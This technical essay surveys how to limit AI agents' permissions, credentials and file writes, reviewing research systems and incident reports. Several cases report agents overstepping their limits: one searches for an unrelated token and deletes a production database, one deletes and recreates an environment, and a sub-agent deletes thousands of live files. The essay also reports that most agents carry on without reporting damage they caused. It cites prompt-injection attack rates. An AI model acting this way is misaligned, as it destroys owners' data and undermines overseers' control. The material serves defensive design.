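Each tool counts as one step ($c_i = 1$). Its risk $r_i$ is 0 if it only reads, 1 if it makes a reversible change and 4 if its effect is irreversible or reaches outsiders. The administrator sets $\lambda$, the weight given to risk. The filter chooses a route that avoids one dangerous tool if it is fewer than $4\lambda$ steps longer. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the filter sometimes chose a short route through a dangerous tool, and its own timing rule then hid that tool. This left the agent stuck, and half the tasks that needed authorisation failed, compared with none at $\lambda = 2$. Nothing dangerous happened in either setting, but setting $\lambda$ too low made the agent much less useful.

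The third thing to work out is the arguments, the values that an agent passes to a tool. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes an example from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office and banking tasks. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent by changing standing order 7 from 1,100 to 1,200. The same tool could redirect order 6, a Spotify subscription, to a stranger's account, so a rule that covers only tool names has to allow both changes or neither.

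On the rented server, a rule about arguments could have limited the agent to the one SSH change the user had approved. For example, a tool could take the name of one setting and its new value, and the rule could allow only `X11Forwarding` and `no`. The agent couldn't have used that tool to write the line that stopped SSH. But someone would have to build the tool, and most coding agents have a general command line instead. Rules about the text of commands are hard to get right because the same deletion can be written in many ways.

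The fourth control covers the data a tool returns. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a narrow calendar tool and a tool for the whole workspace can both answer a calendar question, but the workspace tool may also return emails and files. The agent keeps what it has read even after it loses access to the source, so Parkinson and colleagues propose marking the whole session. Once a session has taken in both untrusted text and private data, it can't write to anything public, even if the agent has since given up its access to the data. This rule blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository, unless the owner makes an exception.

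The last control limits how much of its parent's access a sub-agent receives. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) trace authority from the user to the organisation running the agent, then to the main agent, its sub-agents and finally the tool. They argue that it should only shrink along the way. For example, an agent fixing a build could give a sub-agent access to only the build logs. In Parkinson and colleagues' proposal, a sub-agent also inherits the marks of its parent's session, so the parent can't escape a restriction by delegating the work.

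### Widening the list when the record supports it

A list of permissions drawn up in advance will sometimes leave out one the task needs. The usual solution is for the agent to ask the user, but Parkinson and colleagues cite a report that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts. Perhaps nearly all of those requests were reasonable, or perhaps users had stopped reading them.

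Their alternative, elastic least privilege, lends permissions to the agent and takes them back. The agent always holds a small baseline. Its owner also sets an envelope, which is the most it can borrow without a change of policy, and the organisation sets a ceiling of combinations that no agent may ever hold. The software that issues credentials makes each loan for a limited time, in their example up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Loans draw on a budget that refills gradually, and the agent can see the price of each before it asks. The price per minute is

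$$\rho = \frac{1}{1-\varphi} \sum_g h_g w_g$$

where $w_g$ is the weight of each loan $g$ (1 for reading, 3 for writing, 9 for administering), $h_g$ starts at 1 and grows with repeated requests, and $\varphi$ measures how close the session is to a forbidden combination, from 0 to 1.

In the example, the ceiling forbids a session from combining untrusted text, private data and a way to change things or send data out. An agent that has to fix a build in a public repository has already read public issues, which count as untrusted text. It therefore has one of the three properties, so $\varphi = 1/3$ and the multiplier is 1.5. Borrowing read access to the code costs $1.5 \times 1 = 1.5$ units a minute. Write access to the repository adds a second property, which raises $\varphi$ to $2/3$ and the multiplier to 3, so the two loans together cost $3 \times (1 + 3) = 12$ units a minute. The price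 then rises to 14 because the agent has asked twice in a short time. If the agent reads for six minutes, writes for six and returns both loans, it spends 93 units. Asking for both at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would cost 240, and the agent would hold write access more than three times as long.

These numbers come from a short simulation that Parkinson and colleagues made to illustrate the idea, and they acknowledge that a model might ignore the prices. The loans would still expire on time, but this protection works only if every credential comes from the issuing software. A token left in one of the tools would defeat it.

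The fourth step of the procedure uses the log of loans. If an agent has borrowed the same permission in enough of its recent tasks, the system suggests adding it to the baseline. It also suggests removing baseline permissions that have gone unused for a while. The owner decides in both cases, because frequent use shows that the agent needs a permission but not that letting the agent hold it permanently is safe.

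### Whether anyone can do this for every task

The obvious objection is that nobody has time to rewrite permissions for each piece of work, as Kanchi says of companies. Parkinson and colleagues cite evidence for this even where the work is entirely predictable. In a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are scripts with steps written in advance, 99.8% had more privilege than they needed.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) accepts the objection for people but not for agents. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and choose the permissions before the agent starts.

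Noyan tested ways to limit agents' permissions on 600 tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task was labeled with which of 15 permissions it needed, and each permission had a weight from 1 to 3 according to its risk. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the total weighted risk. Adding a small language model that read each task and chose its permissions raised the reduction to 84.4%.

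The 84.4% figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it also counts permissions that the model removed by mistake. The small model removed a necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks and left an unnecessary one in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, removed a necessary permission in 11% and left an unnecessary one in 42%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system fit for blocking real work should remove a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90 in the permissions it grants. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

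Some of the errors occur because the permissions are too broad. One permission, `database_read`, accounted for a quarter of the small model's unnecessary grants. If the smallest available permission is to read the whole database, a model can't grant access to only one table, however well it understands the task.

The objection holds when people work out permissions by hand, but it is much weaker when software does it. The error rates still matter, since a person has to deal with each task that stops for lack of a permission. But Noyan's test used only a small model and a cheap one, and a company can reasonably start with the agents that do the same few kinds of task every day.

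### Progent: a model writes the rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, also have a model choose the permissions, but the model writes them as rules that cover arguments as well as tools. Progent sits between the agent and its tools and enforces these rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions, such as a particular recipient. Progent checks the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent gets a message explaining why a call was blocked, so it can try another approach.

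A model writes the first rules from the user's request and can propose changes as the work goes on. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. The first rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a chat service. The model then proposes also allowing the tools for reading email, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack. Once the agent has found the name, the model proposes limiting posts to that recipient.

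Progent treats these two changes differently. Let $A(P)$ be the set of all calls that policy $P$ allows. When the model proposes a new policy $P'$, a solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

If so, the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, and Progent applies it at once. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval from a person or a fixed setting. The rule-writing model may be mistaken or manipulated, but it can't widen the agent's permissions without that approval. Only 6% of proposed changes on AgentDojo were expansions, so reviewing them all by hand would have taken little work.

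Shi and colleagues measured safety by how often attacks succeeded when an outsider planted instructions in the data the agent read. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. With a simpler defence that removed whole tools regardless of their arguments, agents completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded.

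For those results, Progent approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the improvement came from the rules the model wrote, not from the solver's guarantee. The first policy alone cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded.

A low attack rate doesn't prove that permissions are tight, either. In the AgentDojo test, Progent allowed harmless-looking read-only tools for every task, whether or not the task needed them. Sharma and colleagues measure this excess access directly in *Ajar*. They test a defence on calls that the agent never made and the task doesn't need, and record how many it would have allowed, giving more weight to calls that are irreversible or affect other people.

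They applied this to Progent and four other defences, including Claude Code's Auto mode, which spares users most permission prompts. Two of the five left almost the same amount of privilege open, but agents completed 37 percentage points more tasks under the very slightly tighter one. Tightening permissions evidently doesn't have to reduce useful work much, though another of the defences was tight partly because it refused calls that agents were entitled to make for their tasks.

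### PAuth: the request sets the permissions

PAuth goes further by working out the exact calls that a request implies. It responds to OAuth, the standard that many websites use to let a program act in a user's account. OAuth can give an agent permission to make transfers, but can't limit it to sending $100 to Bob. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that finer categories wouldn't solve this. A limit of $500 still lets the agent send $499 when the user said $100. And for a request like "pay a quarter of my credit card balance", nobody knows the amount until the agent looks up the balance.

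PAuth works in four stages:

1. The user signs the text of the request, and every service involved gets a copy.
2. A model at each service translates the request into a short program in a restricted language.
3. Ordinary software extracts from that program the call that the service should expect and the conditions for it.
4. During the task, each service signs the values it returns and attaches a record of where they came from, so that the next service can check them.

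In one example, a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the card balance is over $1,000. Citi returns a signed balance of $1,200. Chase checks that this is over $1,000, divides it by four and accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay somebody else, Chase asks the user first.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth with 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth held back all 634 calls and would have asked the user about each. All 100 tasks ran without questions when the requests spelled out every detail, but only 71 did with the benchmark's original wording. The other 29 requests left something out or referred to information stored elsewhere. "Update my rent payment", for instance, had to become a request to set the payment to 1,200. The agent can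 look up such details and offer the user a fuller request to sign, but it presumably needs some read access to look them up.

PAuth spares users a lot of checking, since 44 of the tasks took at least three calls and the user would otherwise have had to check each one. But it suits payments and bookings better than software work, because it prompts the user about any value it can't predict, and nobody can state in advance the exact edit that will fix a failing build. Progent's looser rules suit software work better.

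### When the model misreads the request

Noyan's system, Progent and PAuth rely on a model to infer what the user wants. Surapani and colleagues point out that it is circular to let a model write the policy that is supposed to govern a model.

If the model reads the request too narrowly, the agent lacks a permission it needs, and the task stops or the user gets a question. The agent might also turn to a broader tool, as agents did after errors in Yang and colleagues' scenarios. Those errors were all temporary faults, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents respond to refusals in the same way.

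Reading the request too broadly is worse, because a missing prohibition is easy to overlook. Progent's solver only compares each policy with the one before it, so it won't flag a first policy that allows the agent to delete any account. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can lead to excessive permissions. Noyan's classifier will also grant too much if the task description is misleading.

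Sharma and colleagues argue that a misreading in PAuth will nearly always produce extra questions rather than a wrong action. A mistaken rule does harm only if the agent also makes a mistaken call that matches it, which is very unlikely given how many amounts, dates and recipients are possible. This is convincing when the two mistakes are unrelated, but the agent and the service may well misread a request in the same way. Suppose a user asks an agent to disable Sam's old account, and Sam has two accounts. If both models pick the one Sam uses every day, the call matches the rule, passes every check and locks Sam out. PAuth assumes that requests are unambiguous and that users read them carefully before signing, so its guarantees don't cover this case, even though people commonly make requests like this.

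Surapani and colleagues suggest having the user approve the permissions, using templates for common tasks, or writing policies in a language with precisely defined meanings. Templates look most practical for routine work because a person can check one carefully and then reuse it many times.

A few fixed prohibitions also help. In Progent, an administrator can write rules that apply to every task and that the model's own rules can't override. On a shared server, these could forbid changes to the login service and to other people's accounts and keys, and they would still apply even if the model misread the request. But Progent can only block calls that pass through it. When users install it as a separate proxy, it doesn't cover tools built into the agent, so an agent with a built-in command line has to be limited by the account it runs under.

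## Giving each agent its own account and credentials

A list of permissions has no effect until someone attaches it to an account, and many agents have no account of their own. Some run in their user's session, and others share a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, with scripts and other agents. Both arrangements take minutes to set up but cause problems later.

### What goes wrong with a borrowed account

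Suppose a developer lets a coding agent work in her session. The agent inherits all her access, including any credentials in her files for services unrelated to its work. She accumulated that access over several years and jobs, and nobody decided that an agent should have all of it.

When an agent uses a person's account, the log can't show which of them acted. Suppose someone removes the rule that protects the main copy of a team's code, and the change is logged under Priya's account. If she was at her desk while the agent was running, either could have done it. A shared service account makes the log even less useful, because six agents and a nightly script might all use it. Microsoft's guidance on agent identity describes investigations that stall this way even though no log is missing. Microsoft recommends that every entry record the agent, the role it used, the resource, the action, the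 time and the user it was acting for, with an ID that links the entries for one request across systems. A transcript of the model's replies isn't enough, because it omits the tool calls and the decisions to allow them.

To stop the agent, the team has to shut out whatever shares its credentials, which means either Priya or the other five agents and the script. Changing a shared password also means finding every place that stores it.

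CyberScoop reports that joint guidance recommends a verified identity for each agent and short-lived credentials. The guidance comes from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, according to TechInformed. Detailed standards are less advanced. In the United States, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) was still a draft concept paper in February.

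### Four ways to give an agent access

Most of these arrangements use a token, which usually works for anyone who holds it. The token's scope is the set of resources it gives access to and the operations it allows on them.

| Arrangement | Permissions the agent gets | What the log shows | How to cut the agent off | Main cost | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own session | Everything the user has | The user | End the session and replace any credentials the agent could read | None at the start | Short jobs that the user watches, on a machine with little to lose |
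| Shared service account | Everything any of its programs needs | The shared account | Change the credential for every program | Little at the start, a lot after an incident | Fixed scripts that do the same job |
| Separate account per agent | Whatever its owner assigns | The agent | Disable one account | Someone has to own and review each account | Agents that work regularly in a shared environment |
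| Short-lived token per task | Only what the task needs | The agent and, if the system records it, the task | Revoke the token or let it expire | Software that issues and renews tokens | Unattended work, and tasks that can do damage |

The last two work well together. The agent keeps one account with a few permanent permissions and gets any others temporarily, much as Parkinson and colleagues propose. Microsoft advises against creating a new identity for every task. Each account should also have a named owner, a written purpose and a shutdown procedure that cancels its tokens.

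A separate account can still have far too much access. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad reading role because its first job is only to look for problems. When the team later wants the agent to fix those problems, it grants a role wider than the repairs need and never reviews it. Using separate roles for finding and fixing problems would avoid this.

On a developer's own machine, the agent's account can be a second Linux user. Ordinary file permissions then keep the agent out of the developer's private key files. The developer has to share the project folder with that user, which is a little inconvenient, but the setup costs nothing.

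### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes what an agent did on Friday, April 24, 2026. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes before customers get them. It came across a credential that didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

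The agent needed a token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. The agent used it to send Railway's programming interface (API) a single `volumeDelete` request with a volume's ID. That volume held the live production database, with the customers' data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

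Wiping the volume also deleted all its backups, which Railway's documentation listed as a known limitation. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

*'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered, and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane had been in touch. Both may be right, but Cooper's figure doesn't include the wait beforehand. Crane had contacted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

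*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab, explains that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer sets up any. The deletion had also spread to the records of the customer's own backups, which made those backups look unavailable on Railway's website. So the loss wasn't permanent, though Crane had no way to know that.

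Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated a week after the deletion, announced that volumes deleted through the API would stay recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab says Railway now delays deleting backups too.

### Token, service or agent

Crane partly blames the token's scope. The screen for creating tokens gave no warning that one made for domains could also delete volumes, and he writes that "every token is effectively root". Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had account-wide scope, the widest of all, but concedes that the screen didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. Railway (2026) already knew that people found this hard, having written in January, when it announced a new sign-in method for outside apps, that users who created tokens by hand had to "hope they didn't mess up the permissions".

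A narrower token might not have saved the database, though. Railway's narrowest type, the project token, only works in one environment of one project. A staging token couldn't have touched production, but PocketOS needed this token to manage domains, presumably the ones its customers used, which would have required a production token. In *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*, a complaint on Railway's forum about a different restriction, 0xsikipon says project tokens can create, update and delete volumes. If that was also true in April, a project token for production could have made the same call. Project tokens restrict an agent to one environment but do much less to restrict its actions there. In a forum thread started by mariocodesforfun, another user asks for a read-only token to make using Railway's tools with AI agents safer.

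The service's design also seems to have contributed. A person who deleted the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, while the API deleted it at once and asked for no confirmation. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Railway chose the delay instead. That seems the better default, because deployment scripts call the API with nobody present to confirm, and because a delay also helps a person who confirms the wrong deletion. But it only works if someone notices within two days. A rental company notices a missing booking system immediately, but an archive that people open once a quarter could be permanently deleted before anyone looks.

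The agent's own choices matter too. Nobody had asked it to delete anything or to look for other credentials. Deleting any volume was overreach, and deleting the production one was probably also an error. Crane published the agent's explanation, in which it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. An explanation that a model writes afterwards, when asked, is weak evidence of what led to the action, and the request itself is much better evidence. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive commands, but the rule was about git, the tool that tracks versions of code. A careful reader would have applied it to databases too, but that is a lot to expect from one sentence in a prompt.

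Both reports of the incident give less attention to a simpler precaution, which is running the agent under its own Linux account. The token was in a file on a PocketOS machine, and the agent could open that file, presumably because it was running as the developer. If the agent had run under its own account, and the file had been readable only by its owner, the agent would have got "Permission denied". It might have tried something else, but it wouldn't have had that token.

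The token identified PocketOS's account but didn't show that an agent was using it, so Railway couldn't have caught the mistake by looking at who sent the request. Abdelwahab says the API handled the call just as it would one from a deployment script.

### The Kiro outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the paper that the engineers had let the agent work without intervening. Employees also described a second incident, and the senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

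Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The disruption affected one service, a tool that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon said that a misconfigured role was the cause and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

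The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In its rebuttal, Amazon doesn't mention the deletion or deny that Kiro chose it. Amazon also called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial applied only to AWS.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about blame. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But a person would have had to think that deleting it was a good idea, and an experienced engineer might well have looked for a smaller repair first. Kiro usually requests authorisation, and Amazon hasn't said whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned the requests off.

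Even if Amazon's version is entirely correct, it is a good argument against letting agents use engineers' accounts. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, which also draws on the Financial Times, says the AI tools had the same permissions as human workers. When an agent works under an engineer's role, it also gets any permissions that role was given by mistake. Someone can misconfigure an agent's own role just as easily, but that person at least decides what the agent should be able to do, and can leave out permission to delete an environment.

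Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack points out that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for agents.

### Letting an agent use a secret it cannot read

PocketOS's agent could use the domain token because it could read it. An agent can also work with a service without ever seeing the credential. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how this works in Docker's sandboxes, closed-off environments for running agents. For GitHub, the steps are roughly these:

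1. The user stores a GitHub token in the computer's own password store, outside the sandbox.
2. Inside the sandbox, the agent's software has only a placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`.
3. The agent sends GitHub a request containing the placeholder.
4. A proxy outside the sandbox, a program that relays the agent's web traffic, checks the destination against a list of addresses for that service.
5. If the address is on the list, the proxy puts the real token in place of the placeholder and forwards the request.

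If the agent copies the placeholder into a log or a public repository, no harm is done, because it is useless anywhere else.

The real token can still enter the sandbox if one setting allows it, and some third-party agents store a real token there if the user signs in from inside. Stored secrets are available to every new sandbox unless the user assigns them to a particular one. On a Linux server without a password store, Docker keeps the secrets in a file protected only by file permissions, so another agent running outside the sandbox under the same account could read them.

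Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar arrangement for agents the company hosts. The system uses a repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox and set up the connection, so the agent can fetch and send changes without handling the token. For other services, a proxy takes the credentials from a vault outside the sandbox. Anthropic considered relying only on tokens with limited permissions, but thought this would mean assuming what its model couldn't do with them, an assumption that gets riskier as models improve.

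Hiding a credential from an agent doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. If PocketOS had given its account-wide token to a proxy that added it to every request to Railway, the agent wouldn't have had to search for a token, because the proxy would have attached one to `volumeDelete` automatically. Docker's handling of SSH keys has the same limitation. The private key stays outside the sandbox, but programs inside can request signatures made with it, so an agent can still log in to machines that accept the key if the sandbox's network rules let it connect. Shlegeris's agent could have reached his desktop this way.

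So the hidden credential also needs a narrow scope. If the service can't limit the credential's scope enough, as with Railway's project tokens, the proxy or another enforcement point has to check each request and refuse deletions.

### How tokens expire

An expiry time limits how long a forgotten or leaked token works. The Railway guide to credentials describes access tokens that last one hour. An app can also receive a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without the user signing in again.

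Short-lived tokens can be slower to cancel than long-lived ones. When a user deletes one of Railway's ordinary API tokens, it stops working immediately. When a user withdraws an app's access, its refresh token stops working immediately, but any access token it already has works until it expires, up to an hour later. A token with a lifetime of $L$ minutes that was issued $a$ minutes ago will work for another $L - a$ minutes. For one-hour tokens, that averages 30 minutes if the user withdraws access at a random moment. This falls short of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, under which the agent's next request would fail. A team that needs to stop an agent instantly should find out beforehand which kind of token it has and practise the shutdown, as Microsoft advises.

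If the domain token had lasted an hour, it would probably have expired before the agent found it in the file. Expiry would not have stopped an agent with a valid token from completing the deletion, which took nine seconds.

Long tasks make this harder, since a job that runs overnight needs its token renewed several times. If the agent holds the refresh token, it can keep renewing its access for as long as the user's consent lasts, so the one-hour limit only restricts someone who has copied an access token. It's better for software outside the agent to renew the token and to stop when the task ends.

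### Agents that a whole organisation shares

Separate accounts work less well when one agent serves many people. Suppose a company puts an agent in its group chat. The personnel manager uses it to look things up in the staff records, so its account can read them. A salesperson who can't open those records then asks the agent which employees are about to leave the company, and it checks the records and answers. The records system allows the lookup because the request came from the agent's account. This is the same confused deputy problem as with the intern and the company wiki, except that the agent discloses information instead of making a change.

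Let $U_i$ be the set of actions that person $i$ may take directly. An agent that can help everyone with everything needs an account with permissions

$$A = U_1 \cup U_2 \cup \dots \cup U_n$$

When person $i$ asks for something, the actions in $A \setminus U_i$ are ones that person could take only through the agent. The set grows as more people with different jobs start using it. The limit should come from an enforcement point, not from the agent's instructions, and it should allow only

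$$A \cap U_i$$

One option is to have the agent act with a token from the person who made the request. Railway's sign-in for outside apps works similarly. The user chooses which projects to share, and an app can't get a higher level of access than the user has. If requests come through chat, the chat software has to verify who sent them, because a name in the text of a message doesn't prove who wrote it. Microsoft adds that each service should check permissions on every call rather than assume the agent's software has already done so.

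Reading is harder to control than writing. If the agent looks up salaries for the personnel manager and then answers the salesperson in the same session, the figures are still in the text it is working from. Each person needs a separate session, or the software must track what each session has read, as Parkinson and colleagues propose. In a group channel, everyone sees the reply, so the agent should draw only on information that all members may read, not just the person asking. In a large channel, that may not be much.

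Scheduled jobs run without a person making each request. An agent that compiles a sales report every Monday should use its own account, with access only to the sales figures, instead of the token of whoever set up the job.

Borrowing the requester's permissions also brings back the problem with Priya's session, because an agent working for an administrator could do whatever the administrator can. $A$ should therefore be small as well. If the shared agent's own limit covers only editing the wiki, it can't disable someone's account, even if the head of IT asks it to.

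## Keeping an agent's writes separate until they are accepted

An agent that can edit only the wiki can still ruin the wiki. Permissions limit which data an agent can reach, but every write to that data takes effect at once, including the wrong ones. Write isolation puts a step in between:

1. The agent reads a copy of the shared data, or the original through a read-only view.
2. It writes to an area of its own that nobody else relies on.
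3. A separate step compares that area with the shared data, checks the differences and merges those that someone accepts.

An agent shouldn't be able to merge its changes into the real files by itself. In *Aegis OS* (2026), an agent can read, write, delete and roll back in its own workspace without approval, but merging the result into the real files requires it. *StagedWorkspace* (2026), a design for agents that do office work, keeps the accepted files next to a journal of proposed changes. Each entry records who proposed the change, which file it affects and a fingerprint of the version the change was based on, so the merge step can check whether the file has changed since.

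*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, of which 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Overwriting made up 44% of the harm, deletion made up 39%, and the rest was leaked secrets, which cannot be taken back. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, nobody could fully repair the loss. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so relying on agents to report their own mistakes makes little sense. People mostly report serious losses, so the figures probably overstate how often damage is permanent.

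### Five ways to separate files

The table runs roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Means | What the agent gets of its own | What it still shares | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directory or git worktree | A second set of project files | The account, and everything that account can write to | Any command whose path or link leads out of the directory |
| Separate user account | Files that belong to that account | The kernel, the network, temporary folders, disk space | Writes to anything that other accounts have opened to it |
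| Container with read-only mounts | Its own view of the file system | The kernel, the network, every writable mount | Writes to those mounts, requests to other services |
| Copy-on-write layer | A private version of each file it changes | The kernel, the network, running services | Everything that isn't a file change |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system with its own kernel and disk | The hardware, the network, folders mounted from the host | Writes to those folders, requests to other services |

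The ranking isn't strict, because a container limits where an agent can write and a copy-on-write layer makes its writes reversible, so the two work best together. None of the five stops agents from competing for ports, job queues and usage quotas. The middle three also depend on the agent not having root on the host, because an agent with root can usually change or remove the separation.

**A git worktree** is an extra working folder attached to an existing repository. It shares the repository's stored history but has its own files and its own index, which is Git's list of what goes into the next commit. *claude code ate my repo*, by spikelab, describes what can go wrong without a separate index. Ten Claude Code sessions were running at once on one repository with a shared index, and a commit in one session deleted 876 files unrelated to its task. Running the sessions in a container didn't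 help, because they could all still write to the same repository.

Worktrees contain only the files that Git tracks, so they often lack local settings and large data sets. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) adds that a worktree duplicates every tracked file whether or not the agent will change it, and that Git handles large binary files badly. Linking the missing folders in from the main copy makes them available, but the agent's writes to those folders then change the shared data.

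The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* page lists a case dated September 19, 2026, in which a Claude Code user had reportedly authorised an agent to repair isolated copies of software for analysing historical stock-options data. A sub-agent allegedly followed Windows directory junctions, links that make one folder appear inside another, out of the copies and into the live project. There it allegedly deleted about 48,218 files, along with Git's store of the project's history, in 103 seconds, too fast for anyone to step in. The entry relies on a single report that nobody has independently verified. The mechanism is plausible, though, because some programs treat a junction as an ordinary folder, so a delete that starts inside the copy continues in the original.

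Software that checks paths has to account for symbolic links. Suppose a rule lets an agent write anywhere under `/work/copy`, and `/work/copy/data` is a link to `/srv/live`. The path `/work/copy/data/prices.csv` passes the check, but it leads to `/srv/live/prices.csv`, which is outside the allowed directory. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* therefore advises resolving links before checking the path.

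A separate user account for the agent avoids this problem because the kernel follows the link, then checks permissions on the real destination. If only the developer's account can write to the live project, the agent can't delete its files, either directly or through a link. Giving the agent's account write access to the live folder for convenience removes this protection. It's safer to let the agent read the project, work in its own copy and submit its changes as a Git branch for the developer to merge.

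**A container** runs programs on the host's kernel but gives them their own view of the file system, made up of a prepared image and any mounted host folders. A read-only mount rejects all writes. A sensible setup mounts the original project read-only and gives the agent an empty writable folder for its results. Inside the container, a link to `/srv/live` is normally broken unless that folder is also mounted.

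Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, offers read-only mounts, read-write mounts and a third mode that allows writing but not deleting. The third mode would stop a mistaken `rm`, but an agent that can write to a file can usually empty it, which is just as bad. Zhong and colleagues' reports include files cut to zero bytes.

### Copy-on-write layers

A copy-on-write layer spares the agent a full copy. The agent appears to have all the shared files, but the system makes a private copy of a file only when the agent first changes it. Let $B$ be the shared files and $\Delta$ the agent's layer. When the agent reads the path $p$, it gets

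$$V(p) = \begin{cases} \Delta(p) & \text{if the layer has an entry for } p \\ B(p) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the agent deletes a file, the layer hides it with a marker and leaves the original in place. Accepting the work applies $\Delta$ to $B$, and rejecting it discards $\Delta$. *Sandlock* (2026) shows that an ordinary account can set up such a layer without root.

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a version called BranchFS for agents that try several solutions at once. Each attempt gets its own branch while the shared files stay frozen, and the first branch to commit invalidates the others. This suits one agent testing three fixes for the same bug, but not three agents doing different jobs, because BranchFS can't combine their work. Links are a weak point here too, since a link with a full path outside the branch leads to the unprotected original.

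YoloFS, built by Zhong and colleagues, covers the whole file system, so a link can't lead out of it. This is useful because 42% of the harmful cases they studied involved damage outside the project folder. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can accept the final result.

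The YoloFS evaluation used 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted the documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it took the damage for normal behaviour. One of these involved a deployment script that copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. The changes were still waiting for the user's approval, so a careful user could have rejected them. Eleven tasks on tiny projects can't give a reliable success rate, but they suggest that agents miss a lot of damage because nothing shows it to them.

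Reviewing the result once can also take less effort than approving each command. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and it asked the user an average of 0.4 questions per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 without it. Users could still approve a final list of several hundred changes without checking it carefully.

In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared their own layer of this kind with Git as a way to recover from an agent's failed step. They ran five scripted failures three times each and checked whether work could continue after the rollback. Git's `restore` command left a median of 73 differences in the files, and work couldn't continue in any of the 15 runs. Resetting the repository and deleting untracked files worked in 12 runs, but failed in the other three, where the agent had changed file permissions, which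 Git mostly doesn't record. Cordon worked in all 15. The permission failures matter for lockouts because a stray `chmod 777` on login keys would survive a Git reset.

The table gives the cost of each system in its authors' own tests.

| System | Cost of separating the work | Cost of accepting or undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis OS | 0.71 to 6.28 ms to set up a workspace of 100 to 1,000 files | Not among the timings |
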